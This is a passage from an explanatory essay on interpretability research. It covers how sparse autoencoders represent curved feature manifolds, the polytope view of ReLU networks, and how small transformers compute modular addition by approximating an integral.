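A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curve from individual directions, but it may need many of them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this for points on a circle, using autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents. Suppose the latents are evenly spaced and the circle has radius 1. With four latents, a point midway between two of them needs both at strength 0.71, for a sparsity penalty of $1.41\lambda$. With eight latents, the highest penalty on the circle is $1.08\lambda$, and with 24 it is $1.01\lambda$. Extra latents therefore keep lowering the loss slightly, and an autoencoder may use latents on a common curve that could have represented rarer features.

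*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes several ways a dictionary can represent a curve. The dictionary captures the curve if the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on it, with only their strengths changing. It tiles the curve if different latents cover different stretches. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many redundant latents are active at once and few are specific to one stretch. In tests with artificial curves and surfaces, capture worked best when about four latents were active at a time. Dictionaries for language models mostly showed dilution, so the curve was rarely visible in any single latent.

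This helps explain why steering with a single latent can fail. Suppose one latent points towards Tuesday. Adding it at strength 1 to the vector for Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in angle but 1.8 times as far from the centre as any day's vector. The analyst also has to subtract the vector for Monday to reach Tuesday.

### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* starts from the nonlinear step, which curved features still leave out. A ReLU unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The points where units switch divide the space of inputs into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and within each region the whole network is a single linear function plus a constant.

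Suppose a network has inputs $x$ and $y$, and its output is the sum of two units,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-2).$$

The lines $x = y$ and $x + y = 2$ divide the plane into four regions.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Example input | Output formula | Effect of raising $y$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 1) | $0$ | none |
| on | off | (1, 0) | $x - y$ | lowers the output |
| off | on | (1, 2) | $x + y - 2$ | raises the output |
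| on | on | (3, 1) | $2x - 2$ | none |

The direction $y$ therefore has no fixed effect. Changing an input's length can also change the direction of the output, not only its size. The input (1, 0.5) gives the unit outputs (0.5, 0), while (2, 1), twice as long in the same direction, gives (1, 1). In InceptionV1, scaling up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

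Regions describe a ReLU network exactly, but there are far too many to study one by one. Twenty units can make over a million regions when they have 20 inputs, compared with at most 211 when they have two. The paper therefore proposes treating groups of neighbouring regions as features, since regions that differ in only a few units usually compute similar functions.

The evidence for this proposal is mixed. In GPT-2 small, grouping tokens by which units were on produced some groups with a clear meaning. In InceptionV1, region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, but only after training. However, directions found by matrix factorisation also had mostly consistent meanings across regions. Scaling activations up also often changed the predicted class where boundaries were sparse, which the theory didn't predict.

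A region also differs in kind from a part, because it describes the state of every unit at once. Any given input therefore puts the network in exactly one region, and regions don't interact or combine as Simon's subsystems do. Regions may be more useful for showing where a description in terms of directions fails than for replacing that description.

### Modular addition

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number $p$, as on a clock, where 11 + 3 = 2. Researchers understand the features of small transformers trained on this task unusually well. The networks place each number $a$ on several circles, at $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$, where $k$ is a different multiple of $2\pi/p$ for each circle.

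Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a network's score for each possible answer $c$ was approximately a sum of terms $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which are largest when $c$ is correct. The trigonometric identity

$$\cos k(a+b) = \cos ka\,\cos kb - \sin ka\,\sin kb$$

suggested how it got there. The factors on the right were features of the MLP layer's input, so Nanda and colleagues concluded that the layer multiplied them. They checked this by running every possible input, but didn't explain how ReLU units could multiply. A later guess was that they approximate the squares of a sum and a difference, the method of multiplying described earlier.

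Zhong and colleagues (2023) found another method in networks with fixed attention weights. On a clock face, the average of the points for 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4, the correct sum. For 11 and 3, the average lies in the direction of 1, and doubling the angle gives 2, the correct sum on a 12-hour clock. In these networks, attention computes the average and the MLP layer doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues also established the doubling by running every input, so the layer's inner workings remained unexplained.

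Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the layer doubles the angle. For a given $k$, each unit has its own phase $\phi$, which determines the angle at which it responds most strongly. Apart from scale factors, the unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big)$ and contributes to the score for $c$ with weight $\cos(kc+2\phi)$. If the phases are spread around the circle, adding up the units approximates an integral:

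$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

Each unit supplies the area of one rectangle under the curve. The integral for the correct answer is 0.67. Eight evenly spaced units would give a value between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the inputs, and 16 would give a value between 0.65 and 0.69.

In a trained network with 512 units, the phase of a unit's output weights was almost exactly twice the phase of its input, as the integral requires. The sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on this error from the weights alone. The limit was 48% to 70%, much higher than the true error, but deriving it used an understanding of the layer, which running every input does not require.

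Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every relevant unit, and 78 of those closely followed the doubling rule at every main frequency.

The integral also leaves part of the computation unexplained. The average of two opposite points, such as 1 and 7 on a clock, is the centre of the circle, which has no direction to double. Yip and colleagues found that the same units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and that this compensates when the average is close to the centre. They studied networks with fixed attention, so their result doesn't settle how the MLP layer works in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

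Studying the features alone couldn't have shown which of these accounts is right, because the layer receives sines and cosines of the two numbers and produces sines and cosines of their sum whether it multiplies, approximates squares or approximates an integral. Yip and colleagues discovered that it approximates an integral by looking at the phases of individual units. No unit stands for a number or a sum, and each unit's contribution makes sense only as one of the many rectangles that approximate the integral. In this network, the circles best describe the layer's inputs and outputs, but explaining how the layer gets from one to the other requires the units.
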